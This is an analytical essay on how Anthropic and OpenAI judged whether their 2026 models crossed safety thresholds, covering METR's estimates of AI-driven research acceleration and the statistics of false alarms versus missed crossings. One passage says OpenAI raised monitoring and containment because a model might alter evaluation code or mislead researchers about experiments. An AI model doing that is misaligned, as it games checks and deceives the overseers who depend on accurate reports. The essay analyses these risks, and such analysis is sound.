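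OpenAI faced a harder choice in August, because a Critical rating calls for safeguards during development as well as at release. On 7 August it said that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical in cybersecurity. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stronger controls. On 1 September it concluded that Astra did meet the threshold.

### How fast is research at Anthropic getting?

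By August, Anthropic's threshold for AI research had become a doubling in the pace of AI progress. In its public Risk Report that month, the company acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR used figures in the private report to calculate a value of 1.97 for one of the leading indicators.

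METR published two reports on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, and found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which Anthropic treats as an early warning. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

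The other publication was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal records on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They could see scores for unreleased models but did not try those models.

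The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they had risen before. The recent rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. The ratio is higher than in Anthropic's own recent system cards partly because METR could include models that the company had not released:

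| Source | Estimated pace, relative to the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's private Risk Report, August | just below 2 |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | at least 1.5 |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | about 1.7 |
| METR, November | 1.9 |
| System card for Claude Mythos 5.2, November | 1.88 |

The figures for Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 come from thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. The estimates may not all measure exactly the same thing. Still, readers of the system cards would have seen the pace climb gradually towards 2, although Anthropic had privately put it close to 2 in August. An estimate of "at least 1.5" also cannot rule out a pace of 2, because it sets no upper limit. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 without declaring that it had crossed the threshold,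 which risked a false negative.

METR's estimate of 1.9 is quite uncertain. The interval reflects errors in the models' scores but not the choice of which models to include. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about the tasks' difficulty produce estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Most of the METR team thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Neither 1.3 nor 3 would have surprised the team.

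When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny. METR suggests the gap may exist because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Mowshowitz suggests in thezvi that some of Anthropic's apparent acceleration may come from catching up, since it used to trail OpenAI on Epoch AI's index.

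There is also a question of cause. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Anthropic's threshold compares the pace with the one it would expect without significant help from AI. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, the increase is 0.9. AI would account for 0.72 of that, and other factors would have raised the pace to 1.18 without it. The effect of AI alone is then

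1.9 / 1.18 ≈ 1.6

On this reading, AI would have doubled the pace only once the total pace reached about 2.7 times the old one. That figure is inside METR's confidence interval but well above its central estimate. However, the 80 percent is a subjective guess, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share.

The same investigation provides a rough check on Anthropic's spring argument. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express notes that this was double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, since employees voted with emoji reactions and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. But if employees exaggerated, the pace nearly doubled with an even smaller productivity gain. Anthropic's claim that a doubling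 would take a fortyfold gain therefore looks much too reassuring, even after allowing for the share of the acceleration that AI did not cause.

Readers cannot check most of this. METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to verify, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up, increasing the risks that worry METR. In his statement, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a report on where Anthropic stood relative to its own policy.

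### The verdict on Claude Mythos 5.2

A few days after METR's reports, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2. In the system card, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe using the model internally had doubled the pace of its AI research. Its own estimate of the pace of progress was 1.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. When Anthropic repeated the calculation 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or higher.

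Mowshowitz, who quotes these figures in thezvi, accepts Anthropic's verdict on biology but calls this one untenable. He argues that if the threshold is 2 and the interval includes 2, Anthropic cannot rule out that the model has reached the threshold and must treat it as though it has. He considers the limitations that Anthropic listed easy to overcome, and suspects that the company wanted to avoid that conclusion.

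Statistically, he is right that these results cannot rule out a crossing. If the probability of a crossing is 32 percent, the loss-ratio rule supports a verdict of "below" only if a missed crossing is at most 0.68/0.32, or about 2.1, times as bad as a false alarm. Few people who worry about runaway AI research would accept such a low ratio. However, the 32 percent is only a stand-in for that probability, because the repeated calculations do not cover doubts about the benchmarks or about how much of the acceleration AI caused.

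Anthropic has two possible defences. One is that its statement was about the effect of using AI, which could be smaller than the total acceleration, as in the calculation above. This is reasonable, but it depends on AI's share of the acceleration, which nobody can measure well. It therefore makes it less likely that the threshold was crossed, but doesn't rule it out.

The other is that the estimates and the release concern different models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August and September, and Model 4 in September and October. Mythos 5.2 is a variant of Model 3. Mowshowitz associates METR's estimate with Model 4, which was still unreleased. METR had also tested an early version of Model 3 for the system card that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

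This defence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers who built Model 4 could not have used the finished model to build it. Its high score must partly reflect help from earlier models, possibly including Model 3. Mowshowitz thinks it plausible that Anthropic deliberately weakened Mythos 5.2 to keep the figure below 2. Nobody has shown that, and if Anthropic feared spreading these skills, it would have had good reason to limit them anyway. Weakening the released version also does not slow research inside Anthropic if its staff use a stronger one.

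The day after the release, Anthropic updated its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public. The update disclosed that Anthropic had determined it met the AI research threshold. For the policy to apply, Anthropic need only "observe or expect" the specified acceleration. The company wrote that it based its determination on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

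The statements in the system card and the S-1 are compatible if the first is only about Mythos 5.2 and the second is about the company. But the threshold includes expected acceleration, so an answer about one model does not settle whether Anthropic has met it. Mowshowitz agrees that future models will cross the threshold and maintains that it has already been crossed. Ajeya Cotra of METR similarly wrote that, from her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration, according to thezvi.

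In the S-1, Anthropic also admitted that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it had occurred, and that this might happen again. The admission is consistent with METR's view that the July models may already have crossed the threshold. If they had, Anthropic's verdict was a false negative for about four months, although METR judged that the risk of catastrophe was low at the time.

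This is easier to see in November than it was in the spring. Greenblatt, who had criticised the evidence for Opus 4.5, expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

Anthropic also judged Mythos 5.2 to be below its higher threshold for cybersecurity, which a model reaches if it can carry out whole operations alone while developing new attacks and adapting to stay inside a network. The model had nearly saturated ExploitBench and solved 341 of the 869 tasks on ExploitGym, which includes some impossible tasks. Mowshowitz asks which result would have changed this verdict, though he does not claim it was wrong. The passages he quotes from the system card do not contain an answer.

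### OpenAI's rating for GPT-6.2 Astra

In the same month, OpenAI declared that GPT-6.2 Astra met its High threshold for AI self-improvement, the first of its released models to do so. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did not. Zvi Mowshowitz lists the five tests OpenAI used, which it split into two stages. In the first stage, a model has to find out why OpenAI's own research experiments failed, and write code that runs faster on an OpenAI chip than a reference version does. In the second, it has to train a small language model more quickly, improve an existing model within a fixed budget, and compete on machine-learning problems. Mowshowitz singles out a very large jump on the training-speed test.

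OpenAI's High level is a much lower bar than Anthropic's doubling of progress, and a model could easily meet the first and not the second. So although Epoch AI's index placed GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 (the version of Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards) almost level, OpenAI's report of a crossing doesn't show that it was more willing than Anthropic to report one. The equivalent test of OpenAI would be whether it declares Critical, its threshold of fivefold acceleration, while its own estimates still leave room for doubt.

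OpenAI's lower threshold had the practical advantage of letting the company report a crossing without halting anything. OpenAI responded by increasing its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and strengthening containment during internal training and testing. It was especially concerned that a model might alter evaluation code or mislead researchers about their experiments, since such actions can look like ordinary work and affect later models. Mowshowitz praised the company for admitting the crossing but doubted that the safeguards would be enough when it mattered most.

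### Do developers accept false alarms when safeguards are cheap?

The rule for choosing between errors implies that a developer should act on weaker evidence if the safeguard imposes little burden. The table lists the nine decisions developers made when the scores left them unsure.

| Decision | Verdict | Error risked | What a positive verdict involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, weapons | Treated as over | False positive | Narrow classifiers, stronger security |
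| ChatGPT agent, biology | Treated as over | False positive | Safeguards for biology |
| Claude Opus 4.5, AI research | Below | False negative | A higher level of safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6, AI research | Below | False negative | A higher level of safeguards |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, cyber | Treated as over | False positive | Monitoring, special access for defenders |
| Claude Mythos 5, novel weapons | Below | False negative | Little beyond existing protections |
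| GPT-6 Astra in August, cyber | Treated as possibly over | False positive | Paused work, controls during development |
| Claude Opus 5.5, AI research | Below | False negative | Outside review of a redacted Risk Report |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, AI research | Below | False negative | Outside review of a redacted Risk Report |

The first five decisions fit the idea well. Both companies added targeted safeguards without proof, and Anthropic cleared Opus 4.5 and 4.6 when crossing the threshold would have required much more. Its sabotage report for Opus 4.6 fits too, since the company took the easy step of writing it without accepting the verdict that would have required it.

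The low burden of safeguards explains the later decisions less well. OpenAI acted on its doubts about Astra even though this interrupted its own work. By the time of Mythos 5, Anthropic had changed its policy, and crossing a threshold no longer led automatically to heavy safeguards. At the threshold for novel weapons, the company had committed only to protections at least as strong as those it already used. If the low burden were the whole explanation, Anthropic should have found it easy to treat Mythos 5 as over that threshold.

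A positive verdict may still have had drawbacks for the company that no safety policy mentions. Announcing that AI has doubled a company's pace of research gives regulators a reason to intervene and competitors a reason to hurry. The company may also face calls to slow down, particularly when its own chief executive has just asked the industry to do so. Neither company has published an estimate of these drawbacks, so outsiders cannot tell how much they influenced the verdicts.

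Nine decisions can prove little about whether the burden of a safeguard influenced developers, because the result depends on which safeguards count as low-burden. If only the first two precautions and the one for GPT-5.3-Codex count, then three of the four precautionary decisions involved low-burden safeguards and none of the other five did. If burden had no influence, all three would fall among the four precautionary decisions only once in 21 times. If the last three of Anthropic's decisions also count, the split is three of four against three of five, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in the same direction about 60 percent of the time.

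The verdicts divide just as well by company. OpenAI made three of the four precautionary decisions and none of the five others, a split that would again occur by chance one time in 21. The verdicts divide almost as well by subject, since all the precautions concerned misuse and four of the five "below" verdicts concerned AI research. Developers have years of experience with classifiers for biology and cybersecurity, but no comparable product that makes automated research safe. They may tolerate false alarms where they know how to respond to an alarm, however burdensome the response is.

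These decisions are also a biased sample. They are well known because they were close or because somebody objected, and successive verdicts from one company are hardly independent. OpenAI has cleared models in doubtful cases too. It judged GPT-5.2-Codex below High in cybersecurity because it lacked consistency, although its successor did only slightly better on the benchmark for consistency. With that decision included, OpenAI no longer looks uniformly cautious.
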